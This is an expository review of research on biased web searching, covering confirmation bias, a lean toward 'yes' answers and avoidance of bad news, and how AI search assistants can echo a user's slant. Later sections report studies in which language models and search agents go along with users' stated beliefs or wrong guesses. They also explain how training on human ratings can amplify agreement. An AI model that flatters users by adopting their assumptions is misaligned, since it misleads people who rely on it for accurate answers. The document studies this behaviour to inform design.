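A correlation between beliefs and queries fits both the motivated and the unmotivated explanation of the bias. Leung and Urminsky favour the unmotivated one, partly because few people said they had been trying to confirm what they believed: 8% of those who wrote a search term for their own food or drink, and 11% in the study with the secretly switched results. Excluding them barely changed the findings. Kunda's claim that people feel objective while defending a belief weakens this evidence, because such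 people would also say they were only looking for information.

The topics themselves are more persuasive evidence for positive testing. Most drivers presumably want cheap gas, so a person who expects prices to rise and searches for "gas prices going up" is looking for news she won't enjoy. The correlation for gas prices was still 0.23, higher than for caffeine, so people can't all have been searching for good news. Positive testing explains this result easily. The defence motive doesn't, because few people have much reason to protect a forecast about gas prices.

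Political searches are harder to interpret. After the US election of November 2020, people in states with more Republican voters were more likely to search Google for "Trump won" rather than "Biden won" (a correlation of 0.53 across the states and Washington, DC). Leung and Urminsky present this as voters searching for what they expected. But voters usually expect the result they hope for, and these voters had already committed themselves by voting, so expectation, hope and commitment all predict the same searches.

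### Does chat invite more loaded questions?

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, compared what people ask a search engine with what they ask a chatbot. They recruited 115 Americans and asked each for their view on one contested topic (universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief). The participants then researched the topic and wrote a short essay. Forty used a conventional search engine, 38 a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic: 18 in favour, 20 against and nine neutral.

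Sharma and colleagues counted how many of each person's queries supported their existing view and subtracted the number that opposed it. The surplus was 1.5% of queries with the search engine, 15% with the chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave sources. Chatbot users made about three and a half queries each, so a 15% surplus is roughly one extra supporting query for every two people. About three-quarters of all queries were neutral.

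Despite the extra one-sided questions, attitudes to the topic hardly moved in any group, and the essays in all three leaned towards the writer's existing view by the same amount, about 35 percentage points. The balanced documents may have made up for the slanted questions. Sharma and colleagues then showed everyone two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, search engine users agreed with the supporting article 0.8 points more than with the opposing one, while the gap for chatbot users was 1.8 or 1.9 points, depending on the version. The gap in trust was also wider among chatbot users, but this was clear only for the version with sources.

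If chatting had entrenched people's views, the essays should have shown it too. Chatting may instead have better prepared people to argue with an opponent, or the difference may be a chance result in a small study that tested several outcomes. Nobody rated the articles before searching, so the study can't show whether the gap grew during the search.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write more expressively to a chatbot and treat the exchange as social. One participant began a question about student debt with "College here in the USA is disgusting overpriced and greedy". Few people would type that into a search engine, if only because they have learned that keywords work better. People also tend to adapt to whoever they are talking to, and the surplus of one-sided questions grew when the researchers made the chatbot agree with its users.

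The comparison also has a more ordinary explanation. A full sentence usually reveals its writer's opinion, while keywords like "sanctuary cities funding" don't, even if the person typing them has a strong one. Chat may therefore expose an existing slant. Search engine users could also be selective in which links they opened, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users have no list of links, so their preferences can show only in what they ask and how closely they read. Some of the bias that search users show in their choice of links may appear in chatbot users' questions instead, without any increase in bias overall.

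That would still matter for design. A search engine user who asks a neutral question and then clicks selectively at least sees the titles of the pages she skips. A chatbot user who asks a one-sided question may never learn that such pages exist.

People may also have written different follow-up questions because they got different results, since the search engine matched words by how they sound and the chatbot matched passages by meaning. The chatbot used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is well behind current assistants, and each person searched only briefly. The study is a good reason to suspect that chat makes questions more loaded, but it can't establish how large the effect is today.

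### When beliefs don't show in the query

The clearest evidence against a general tendency to search for one's own side comes from Swiss voters. For *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024), Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues surveyed 1,100 citizens two months before a national vote on two pension proposals, one to pay pensioners an extra month's pension each year and one to raise the retirement age. Each person wrote three search queries they might use to learn about each proposal. Supporters were no more likely than opponents to write favourable queries, and no less likely to write critical ones. Whether people thought a proposal would help or hurt their family made no difference either.

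People's expectations mattered more than their preferences. The odds of a critical query were 1.83 times as high among people who expected a proposal to fail, but these people also wrote favourable queries more often. The critical queries look like positive testing, in which people search for whatever they think is true, but positive testing doesn't predict the increase in favourable ones. The result therefore doesn't show that expectations tilt queries in one direction. Perhaps people who expect a proposal to fail want to know the arguments on both sides.

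Almost 90% of the 6,427 usable queries were neutral, often just the name of the proposal. Only 221 were favourable and 191 critical, so the survey could easily have missed a weak link like the ones Leung and Urminsky found. The voters were also imagining their searches, but real searches look similar. Vziatysheva and colleagues describe an earlier Swiss project that collected people's Google histories and found only 65 queries about upcoming votes, most of them neutral. Among the queries that weren't neutral, supporters of a Covid-19 law tended to look for its benefits and opponents for its drawbacks.

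Vziatysheva and colleagues think that pensions are too mild a topic to produce selective searching. That can't be the whole explanation, because beliefs about caffeine and gas prices predicted queries in the American studies. A better explanation may be that each Swiss proposal had an official name, which gave supporters and opponents the same neutral words to type. Leung and Urminsky don't expect their own theory to hold where a prominent shared cue determines what everyone searches for. If the official names did have this effect, an assistant could reduce narrow questions by offering users a neutral name for what they are asking about.

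A second Swiss survey suggests that offering whole questions is riskier. In *How Beliefs, Knowledge, and Intuition Affect the Way We Search?* (2025), Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues asked 1,070 citizens about an environmental proposal, and had them write their own queries and pick others from a list. How people intended to vote again made no difference to the queries they wrote or picked. But people who doubted that humans cause climate change were more likely to pick queries critical of the proposal. *No Evidence for Selective Exposure in Search Query Formulations* (Bruns, 2025), a report of a conference talk on this survey, calls the expected result the key factor in people's choice of query. The researchers themselves report only that people with no expectation about the result were less likely to write or pick queries that confirmed their beliefs.

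Many assistants suggest follow-up questions for the user to click on. Users who click on them are again choosing among labelled options instead of writing a question, and people's preference for agreeable information is best documented in that kind of choice. Even when a list looks balanced, with both "How does traction relieve pain?" and "Why do doctors doubt traction?", a user who believes in traction can keep clicking on questions like the first.

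Other evidence suggests that some people steer their searches on purpose. For *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms* (2022), Slechten and colleagues had people search for social and political information on a version of Google whose rankings the researchers had altered. The rankings affected what people saw, but people still tailored their searches to keep their earlier beliefs. The more strongly they agreed with a statement, the more they searched for support for it. Working around an unhelpful ranking takes more than typing the first idea that comes to mind. The topics were political, though, so this fits the view that habit explains most searches about coffee and motive matters more in politics.

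### What should happen if the narrowness is unnoticed

If people ask narrow questions without noticing, they should accept a broader answer and find it as useful as a narrow one. Leung and Urminsky tested this prediction by broadening the results people received.

The unmotivated account also differs from the motivational one on what else should help. Urging people to be accurate should do little, because they already think they are being fair. Suggesting a specific opposite question should help more, because it gives them an idea they lacked. What someone stands to lose by being wrong shouldn't matter, so a patient who has paid for six sessions of traction should learn as much from a two-sided answer as one who hasn't booked.

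Leung and Urminsky limit their claim to beliefs that are "sufficiently malleable", and they expect beliefs to change less on polarised topics. This limit is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who ignores a broad answer might have held a firm belief. A fair test would have to measure beforehand how much people have staked on a belief and, separately, how sure they are of it. Someone who is sure may have good reason to change her mind very little, because she already knows a lot.

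The most useful person to test would therefore be a patient who has paid for her sessions but privately doubts that they work. She has little evidence that they do, so if she merely asked a narrow question, a two-sided answer should shift her belief a lot. If she is protecting her decision to pay, the answer should shift her belief less than that of an equally doubtful patient who typed the same question but has paid nothing.

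## The preference for "yes" answers and for good news

People can end up with one-sided information even when they don't favour either side. A student who has never thought about traction may click the page that answers "yes", and a patient may skip a page because it frightens her, whether or not she agrees with it. Both tendencies are easy to mistake for a preference for information that supports existing beliefs. Computer scientists have mostly measured the preference for "yes", using search logs and specially built results pages. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied how people avoid bad news, often in settings that don't involve search engines.

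### "Yes" in the search logs

In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, White (2013), a Microsoft researcher, studied yes-or-no medical questions whose answers physicians agreed on. Human judges read each search result's caption (its title, snippet and web address) and labelled it by the answer it contained. White also analysed a search engine's logs to see how people behaved when searching for such questions.

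Searchers favoured "yes" over "no" by more than the physicians' answers would justify. This doesn't by itself prove that they preferred "yes", because the search engine's results also strongly favoured one answer, usually "yes", whether or not it was correct. Even someone clicking at random would have landed on "yes" more often. The ranking of results also matters, because people click the top ones more often whatever they contain. About half of the answers that searchers settled on were wrong.

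### From clicks to conclusions

Because search logs don't record what people believe, White asked people for their beliefs before and after a search in his follow-up study, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*. He also rearranged the results to see how much he could change those beliefs. When the true answer was "yes", he could get people to answer correctly 74.9% of the time. When it was "no", he could get no higher than 63.1%, even when most results supported "no" and all of those ranked above the rest. He also warned that contradicting people's strong beliefs could backfire, though in Guess and Coppock's later experiments even people with strong views moved towards the evidence.

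Pogacar and colleagues didn't ask about prior beliefs, because a participant who had stated one would have to admit a mistake to change it. They compared groups of answers instead. Each of their ten treatments appeared equally often with mostly correct and mostly incorrect results, so overall the results favoured "helps" and "doesn't help" equally, but participants' answers did not.

| | Answered "helps" | Answered "inconclusive" | Answered "doesn't help" |
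|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful treatment, no search results | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| Unhelpful treatment, no search results | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Helpful treatment, with search results | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| Unhelpful treatment, with search results | 27% | 40% | 33% |

With search results, people were right about 55% of the helpful treatments and 33% of the unhelpful ones. Traction was among the hardest to judge. Only 8% of participants judged it correctly after seeing mostly incorrect results, compared with 46% after seeing mostly correct ones.

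Pogacar and colleagues conclude that people want treatments to work and would sooner call one inconclusive than accept that it doesn't. Two more ordinary explanations also fit the results. One convincing success is enough to suggest that a treatment helps, but a patient who reads that a trial found no benefit may reasonably wonder whether a bigger trial would find one. The pages for and against a treatment may also have differed in strength. For some treatments, the researchers couldn't find eight documents that said the treatment was unhelpful, so they filled the gap with pages about side effects, such as warnings that traction can hurt, which don't tell readers whether the treatment works.

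### Equal supply and known beliefs

In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz ran the best test so far of whether people prefer pages that match their beliefs or pages that say "yes". They asked online workers to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a treatment was to work, and showed them search results. One version used Bing's own results, and the other listed five pages arguing that the treatment helps and five arguing that it doesn't, in random order. Outside judges had rated the two sets of pages as about equally far from neutral (83 and 15 on the same scale). The table gives the share of clicks that went to "helps" pages.

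| Belief before the search | Bing's own results | Balanced results in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment doesn't help (below 30) | 39% | 35% |
| Unsure (30 to 70) | 61% | 59% |
| Treatment helps (above 70) | 75% | 70% |

If belief were the only influence, believers and disbelievers would be mirror images in the balanced version, with each group giving the same share of clicks to its own side. They nearly are. Disbelievers gave 65% of their clicks to pages they agreed with, and believers gave 70%. Log-odds allow a cleaner comparison:

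disbelievers: ln(0.354/0.646) = −0.60

believers: ln(0.704/0.296) = 0.87

The midpoint between the two groups' log-odds is 0.13, and each group is 0.73 away from it. A log-odds of 0.13 corresponds to 53%, so once the effects of belief cancel out, the remaining lean towards "helps" is about three percentage points. Among people who were unsure, the lean was nine points. Belief moved clicks by about 17 points in either direction, so among people who had formed a view, it mattered several times more than the lean towards "yes".

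People's conclusions were much less symmetrical than their clicks. After seeing balanced results, disbelievers raised their average rating from 12 to 39, while believers lowered theirs only from 87 to 81. Some of this difference would occur anyway, because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average when people give them again, and the average in this research was above 50. But a drift towards an average of about 60 would move the disbelievers a little under twice as far as the believers, and they moved four times as far. In the version with Bing's own results, pages that leaned only mildly towards "helps" raised people's ratings, while a page generally had to be firmly negative to lower them. So the preference for "yes" may affect how people interpret pages more than which pages they choose.

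White and Horvitz also found that people who held a view spent about 40 seconds on pages that agreed with them and about 30 seconds on pages that didn't. Garrett found the opposite among partisan news readers. The results may differ because someone paid to answer a health question has little reason to spend time looking for holes in an opponent's case.

These participants weren't patients, and most had probably never worried about the treatments. They rated only whether treatments work, and "yes" is nearly always the nicer answer to that question. The remaining three to nine points could therefore reflect a preference for "yes" answers, for good news, or for whatever makes "helps" pages more inviting to click.

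### Ninety-three clicks out of 96

Bink and colleagues found a far stronger lean toward "yes" in their trial of a coaching copilot. They used a language model to label every search snippet by the answer it contained. One researcher checked 100 of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement. They counted only the first click after each query, so that what someone had read on one page couldn't affect the count. Of these 166 clicks, 93 went to snippets with only a "yes", 3 to snippets with only a "no", and 70 to snippets with both answers or neither.

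Of the 96 clicks on one-sided snippets, 96.9% went to "yes". The larger supply of "yes" snippets explains a good part of that. About 39% of the snippets contained only a "yes" and 19% only a "no", so a person clicking at random among one-sided snippets would have chosen "yes" about 67% of the time. Random clicking would have produced about 32 clicks on "no", but there were three.

Rank might explain the rest. Bink and colleagues didn't control for it, and the results people opened were, on average, third on the page. If "yes" snippets were at the top and "no" snippets were near the bottom, people could have produced this pattern just by starting at the top. White and Horvitz's data make that less likely, since the pages at the very top of Bing's results were no more positive than the top eight as a whole. But Bink and colleagues used a different search engine, about a decade later.

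A bigger worry is that there were only three questions, on traction, melatonin for jet lag, and antioxidants for female subfertility, so the same few "no" pages must have kept coming up. If those pages had dull titles or came from journals that looked hard to read, people may have avoided them for that reason. Pooling the questions could also make the expected figure of 67% too low, if most of the "no" snippets belonged to one question and people who got that question clicked less.

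More than half of the people who opened any result had also been shown an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to answer the medical question wrongly. For traction and antioxidants, the wrong answer is "yes", so some clicks on "yes" pages may have been attempts to check the overview or read more about its answer. Bink and colleagues don't break the clicks down by group, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much the overviews affected which pages people opened.

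The 96.9% figure can't show confirmation bias, because the researchers asked how familiar people were with the topic, not what they believed about it. Familiarity was low, averaging between 1.8 and 3.1 on a seven-point scale, so most people probably had no firm belief to confirm. A preference for "yes" answers or for hopeful ones is therefore a more plausible explanation.

Click data also exclude participants who opened no pages, who were more than a third of the total. One of them explained that most of the websites visibly said the treatment helps. This participant showed no preference among pages, but counted the snippets, which favoured "yes" two to one.

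### How a question attracts its own "yes"

Some of what looks like a searcher's preference may come from the wording of the question. In *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, White and Hassan (2014) traced the slant in health results to the pages available to the search engine, the signals it uses to rank them, and particular words in the query. Words such as "can" and "help" added to the slant. Both are natural in a fair question, but they tend to bring up pages that promise a benefit, like the words in Stafford's coriander search.

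Word matching may also affect which results people click. Search engines choose the sentence in a snippet partly for its resemblance to the query, and they often print the matching words in bold. White and Horvitz describe an experiment on Google in which titles with more bold words attracted more clicks. A "yes" page tends to repeat the question as a statement, so it will often have more words in bold. Someone who clicks whatever looks most relevant will then choose "yes" more often, even without believing or hoping that the answer is "yes".

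Search engines also use past clicks to rank results, so if people click "yes" pages a little more, the engine will move those pages up and the next searcher will see more of them. An AI assistant that writes from the top results therefore reflects the accumulated preferences of earlier searchers, even when its own user asks a neutral question and has no preference.

Wording doesn't fully explain the preference for positive answers, as Hashavit, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* when they let people use real search engines. Their 117 participants read stories about a friend considering a treatment, looked it up however they liked, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They answered 47% of the questions correctly, overrated the treatment in 34% and underrated it in 19%. About as many treatments were effective as ineffective,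 so participants had about as many chances to underrate a treatment as to overrate one.

In a small additional experiment, Hashavit and colleagues changed the story so that the friend had heard that melatonin doesn't help with dementia and wanted this confirmed. Participants still typed neutral queries such as "melatonin and dementia", and they did no better or worse. Since they mostly weren't writing slanted questions, the overrating must have come largely from what they found or how they read it. One source they quoted was a Mayo Clinic page suggesting that melatonin might improve sleep in people with dementia and reduce their evening confusion. A hurried reader could easily mistake this cautious "yes" to a related question for an answer to the original one.

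Wishful thinking is also a weaker explanation here, because the searchers earned a bonus for being right and, with the question being about an imaginary friend, had no personal stake in melatonin.

### Avoiding bad news

Research on good news starts from the finding that people turn down free information. This puzzles economists because, in standard theory, free information can't make a person worse off, since she can always ignore it. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, counts someone as avoiding information if she knows it is available and would decline it even if it were free. Besides refusing to look, this includes not paying attention and interpreting what one reads in a convenient way.

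Investors are a well-known example. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009), found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. An investor who has heard that the market fell already expects her own shares to be down, so looking at her account would confirm what she believes. If she still doesn't look, she can't be trying to protect that belief, though she may not want to be reminded that she picked the shares.

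People sometimes seek information that may be unpleasant, such as a test result they are nervous about. In *How people decide what they want to know* (2020), Sharot and Sunstein propose that people weigh whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand something they often think about. A patient deciding whether to cancel her traction sessions could therefore open the Cochrane review even if she expected to dislike it, because it might help her decide. If she had no decision left to make, her choice to read it would depend only on her feelings and her curiosity.

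Wedderhoff, Chasiotis and Rosman (2022), in *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, tried to separate people's preference for information that confirms their beliefs from their preference for good news about their health. Their 763 German participants, aged 30 to 65 and with no history of heart disease, rated their own risk of developing it. They then took a personality test and were randomly told either that their level of achievement motivation raised their risk or that it didn't. The researchers had invented this link and told participants so at the end. Participants next chose eight of 16 results to read on an imitation Google page. Some results suggested that people like them were at risk, and others suggested that they weren't.

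The score was the number of reassuring results a person picked minus the number of worrying ones, so it could range from −8 to 8. People told they were at risk averaged 1.06, and those told they weren't averaged −0.45. On average, the warning led people to swap about three-quarters of one worrying result for a reassuring one, a moderate effect (d of about 0.53).

People's prior beliefs about their own risk made no detectable difference, either alone or in combination with the feedback. If people had been defending their opinions, those who thought themselves healthy should have reacted most strongly to the warning. Wedderhoff and colleagues conclude that the wish to feel healthy outweighs the wish to be right when health is at stake. But this was a weak test of the role of opinions, because people rated their general risk of heart disease and could not have had an opinion about its link to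 achievement motivation, which the researchers had just invented.

People may also simply have wanted a second opinion, which is sensible after an unexpected claim from a stranger. Each group picked more results that disagreed with what it had just heard. Wedderhoff and colleagues treat the all-clear group's score of −0.45 as no real bias, but with about 350 people in that group, it is roughly three standard errors below zero. Wanting a second opinion can't explain the whole result, though, because the lean away from the warning was more than twice as large as the lean away from the all-clear. Perhaps less than half of the 1.06 reflects the wish for a second opinion, and the rest reflects the wish for reassurance.

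Participants chose what they wanted to read, but a warning didn't lead them to rate the reassuring results as better in quality or the worrying ones as worse. In the death-penalty experiments, by contrast, people marked down the studies they disliked. A person who hasn't dismissed the bad news may still take it in if a designer has the assistant include it in the answer.

Wedderhoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers falsely told people they had an intolerance to a food additive, then offered them links about the intolerance's consequences. Compared with people who had no diagnosis, they chose more links about benefits, such as protection against diabetes, and fewer about harms, such as a weaker immune system. None of the links disputed the diagnosis, so this experiment more cleanly separates looking for good news from denying the diagnosis.

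### Looking for bad news

People who search for their symptoms often favor bad news. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (White and Horvitz, 2013) found that they were significantly more likely to click a caption containing words like "heart attack" or "medical emergency", regardless of its rank. In the same researchers' earlier work, 37% of the top 100 results for "chest pain" mentioned heart attacks, far above the probability that a given chest pain is a heart attack.

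Anxiety is one explanation, and White and Horvitz suggest that search engines should give less weight to clicks that seem to come from fear. But a person with chest pain also has a good reason to read about heart attacks first, because a heart attack would require immediate action. Sharot and Sunstein's account covers both this case and the investor's, because the person with chest pain can respond to bad news by calling an ambulance, while the investor can do little about a fallen market.

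Belief can also lead people towards unpleasant answers. Hillman's participants leaned towards gloomy articles that agreed with them, and Suzuki and Yamamoto (2021), in *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, found something similar in a search task about genetically modified food. They grouped 275 Japanese participants by whether they thought such food dangerous, safe or neither, and strengthened those views with a short text and a video. Everyone then saw 30 results that alternated between "safe" and "dangerous". For the 148 people who thought the food dangerous, pages that agreed with them were also bad news if they had been eating it. Those with low health literacy spent little time on the list of results and chose pages in a biased way, while those with high health literacy spent longer on the list and tried to open pages with different opinions.

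In the German experiment, health literacy appeared to do the opposite. People who scored higher on a test of finding and judging health information favoured reassuring results more strongly after a warning. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it may not hold up. If it does, teaching people to search well could help them find reassurance faster. But the two results may not conflict. In both studies, the more literate people looked for the view they had not just been given, which happened to be the pleasant one, so neither study can show whether they wanted balance or reassurance.

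### An experiment that would separate the three preferences

An experiment that varies belief, hope and wording independently would work best on an obscure topic, such as whether a particular gut bacterium lowers blood pressure, because few people would already have an opinion.

Half the participants would first read a short summary of an early study reporting that the bacterium lowers blood pressure, and half would read one reporting that it doesn't. Everyone would then rate how likely it is that the bacterium lowers blood pressure. To give them something to hope for, the researcher would promise half of them £10 if this claim turns out to be true and the other half £10 if it turns out to be false. Finally, half would see the question "Does this bacterium lower blood pressure?" and half "Does this bacterium leave blood pressure unchanged?" A page reporting that it lowers blood pressure is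 a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second.

Crossing these three factors gives eight groups. In one group, for example, people believe the claim, would earn money if it were false, and see the question worded so that a page supporting the claim answers "no". All eight groups would choose from the same ten pages, five supporting the claim and five opposing it, in a random order. The captions would have as many words in common with one question as with the other, and nothing in bold, so that a preference for matching words couldn't be mistaken for a preference for "yes".

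If P is the chance that a person's first click goes to a page supporting the claim, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + c·B + y·W + g·H

B is 1 for people who believe the claim and −1 for those who don't. W is 1 if a supporting page answers "yes" to the question and −1 if it answers "no". H is 1 for people who hope the claim is true and −1 for those who hope it is false. The number c measures the preference for congenial information, y the preference for affirmative answers and g the preference for good news, and a accounts for anything else that makes the supporting pages more or less attractive.

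The same equation fits White and Horvitz's balanced experiment, but most of its variables barely changed. Every question was about whether a treatment helps, so W was always 1, and H was probably close to 1 for nearly everyone. Their results give 0.73 for c, but only a combined value of 0.13 for a, y and g. Those three could each be tiny, or unattractive pages could be offsetting a strong preference for good news.

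Detecting effects this small requires a large experiment. If y were 0.13, changing the question would move clicks from about 47% to 53%, and a researcher would need roughly 1,800 people making one choice each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same people could be used for all three estimates. Hoping for a £10 prize is also much milder than fearing surgery, so finding no effect of hope in this version would be weak evidence about frightened patients. Giving participants false feedback, as Wedderhoff and colleagues did, and then fully explaining the deception would be a stronger test, but it would raise greater ethical concerns.

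Half of the participants should read pages that the researcher assigns instead of choosing their own, and everyone should rate the claim again at the end. In White and Horvitz's study, disbelievers changed their views so much more than believers did that the largest effect of "yes" may appear only in this last rating. The result would affect how an assistant should handle a question like "Does traction help low back pain?" If the preference comes from the wording, the assistant could correct for it by asking the question both ways in the background. This wouldn't help a patient who dreads the answer itself, and she might need to hear what else she could try for her back in the same sentence as the answer.

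## How an assistant's answer can echo the user

Suppose the back-pain patient tells an assistant, "My physio swears by traction," and then asks, "How does traction relieve low back pain?" Her question presupposes that traction works, which can shape the answer before she has a chance to choose or misread a page.

### From the wording to the answer

An assistant that searches by meaning turns her question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of the passages it could retrieve. Texts about similar things get similar lists. A common way to score the match is by the angle between the two lists:

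similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's list and d is the passage's, and the score is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Only the highest-scoring passages go to the language model. Suppose the system keeps five, and five passages on how traction eases pressure on the discs score between 0.80 and 0.85. If the Cochrane finding that traction has little or no impact scores 0.78, the model never receives it, even though it matched almost as well and would have been far more useful to her.

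The model also receives the earlier conversation. Sharma and colleagues' chatbot put the retrieved passages into a prompt with everything the user had said so far, so the prompt for the fourth answer would still include the physio's enthusiastic remarks.

The order of search results also affects the answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran ten models as search agents, which write their own queries and choose which results to open. A program generated every document, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. In nine of the models, putting the wrong document above the right one raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points. When Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence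 in full, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. The agents could make only three searches or page openings, so they could do little checking. But many real assistants also work from a few top results, and a narrow query can affect which page comes first.

Even when the search returns good passages, a model may accept the assumption in a user's question. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) gives the example of MSG, a flavour enhancer with an undeserved reputation for causing illness. A user could ask neutrally whether science has shown MSG to be harmful in small doses, or ask which "specific health risks" science has proven it to cause. The second wording assumes that MSG is harmful, so a correct answer has to reject that assumption, while an answer that accepts it lists cancer and migraines.

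Kim and Torr tested three small models on questions about common misconceptions, wording each question neutrally and with a slant in either direction. A version of Meta's Llama answered 49% of the questions correctly when they were worded neutrally, but only 4% correctly in all three wordings. Some of that drop would happen without any slant, because a model that is right half the time won't always get the same questions right. On a multiple-choice test, the same model fell only from 63% to 59%. Free-form answers, the kind a search assistant writes, seem more affected by wording.

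### Stating a view and asking for support

Newer models do better when a user only mentions an opinion. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts that stated a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and then asked a yes-or-no question. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported the belief or evidence that challenged it. The ten topics ranged from abortion to the angles of a triangle.

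Adas and colleagues balanced the prompts so that a model with a fixed opinion would go along with the user, or with the instruction, exactly half the time. If a model changes its answer to fit in a share f of cases and otherwise keeps it, the rate r at which it goes along is

r = f + (1 − f)/2, so f = 2r − 1

When instructed to support or challenge the belief, Gemini 3 Pro complied 84% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 59% of the time. By this formula, the instruction determined about two-thirds of Gemini's answers and a little under a fifth of Claude's. When the user only stated a belief, all six models agreed with it between 47% and 57% of the time. Only Qwen 2.5 (57%) and GPT-5 Nano (54%) were detectably above half, which implies that the user's opinion determined about 13% and 9% of their answers, respectively.

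A model that argues one side when told to isn't necessarily being sycophantic, since a student preparing for a debate may want exactly that. Changing an answer about whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees is harder to excuse. On that question, the models followed the instruction 75% of the time. Answers that ignored the instruction would still match it about half the time, so the instruction determined about half of the models' answers. Some models brought in spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where a "no" can be defended. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high made no systematic difference.

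### Asking an agent to check a guess

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu asked questions such as who wrote the (fictional) Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, and three later records named someone else. In one version, the user also said who they thought the author was, naming the wrong person, but added that they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. Even with this tentative hint, six of the nine models with usable results became much less accurate.

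| Model | Fall in accuracy after the wrong guess (points) | Runs that opened evidence for the right answer, without and with the guess | Effect of telling the agent to seek contrary evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 75.5% → 20.5% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 33.0% | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 58.0% → 25.5% | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 74.5% → 67.5% | −10.5 |
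| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 73.7% | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 74.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 73.5% → 75.0% | no clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 76.5% → 78.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 76.5% → 77.0% | not tested |

The two GPT models went wrong mainly in their searches. Luna included the user's suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nobody. This looks very much like positive testing. The search tool matched keywords, so it returned pages about the suggested person. In the 66 runs where Sol opened a page supporting the right author, it never repeated the user's mistake.

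When the user hinted at a wrong answer, Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened the opposing evidence almost as often as they did without the hint. In the runs where they opened it, they still gave the user's wrong answer 18%, 25% and 45% of the time, respectively, compared with 5%, 1% and 23% without the hint.

The added instruction told the agent to search explicitly for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. It helped four of the six models Xiao and Yu tried it on. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more opposing pages, so the instruction probably changed how the model used what it read. MiniMax opened more opposing pages but became less accurate. A designer who checks only whether an assistant consulted both sides could therefore mistake MiniMax's change for an improvement.

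Following the user's lead also has benefits. When the user suggested the right author, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points. If p is the chance that a user's guess is right, guesses help Luna on average only when

30.5 × p > 43.5 × (1 − p)

which means p has to be above about 59%. In the study by Pogacar and colleagues, people judged medical treatments correctly only 43% of the time before searching. The comparison is rough, because those people had three answers to choose from and Luna's figures come from fictional documents about 18 words long, but an assistant that leans on guesses that poor will probably lose by it.

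These results seem to conflict with those of Adas and colleagues, who found that a stated belief barely mattered. The two studies mostly used different models, which may be the whole explanation. But Adas and colleagues also asked about familiar subjects covered in the models' training, whereas Xiao and Yu's agents had to find the answer. A model that doesn't change its answer on a familiar fact to match a user's belief may still search for the user's guess when it has to look something up. The low figures from Adas and colleagues may therefore underestimate sycophancy in search, even for recent models. The larger falls that Xiao and Yu report aren't purely sycophancy either, since treating the user as a reliable source would have the same effect.

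### How training can reward agreement

Part of a model's lean towards the user can come from training on human ratings. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference in their scores:

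P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. Agreement then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, to an answer's score. The usual training method multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β sets how firmly developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.05, an extra 0.2 points multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 98% of the time.

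These numbers are invented. In practice, raters also reward accuracy, which can offset their preference for agreement, but only when they recognise a mistake. Few people can tell whether a confidently written paragraph about spinal traction is right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred.

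Ratings from ordinary use are less clear. In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues let chatbot users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The averages imply about 22 thumbs-up for answers that agreed with the user and 16 for answers that didn't. But agreeable answers also received more thumbs-down, about six compared with three.

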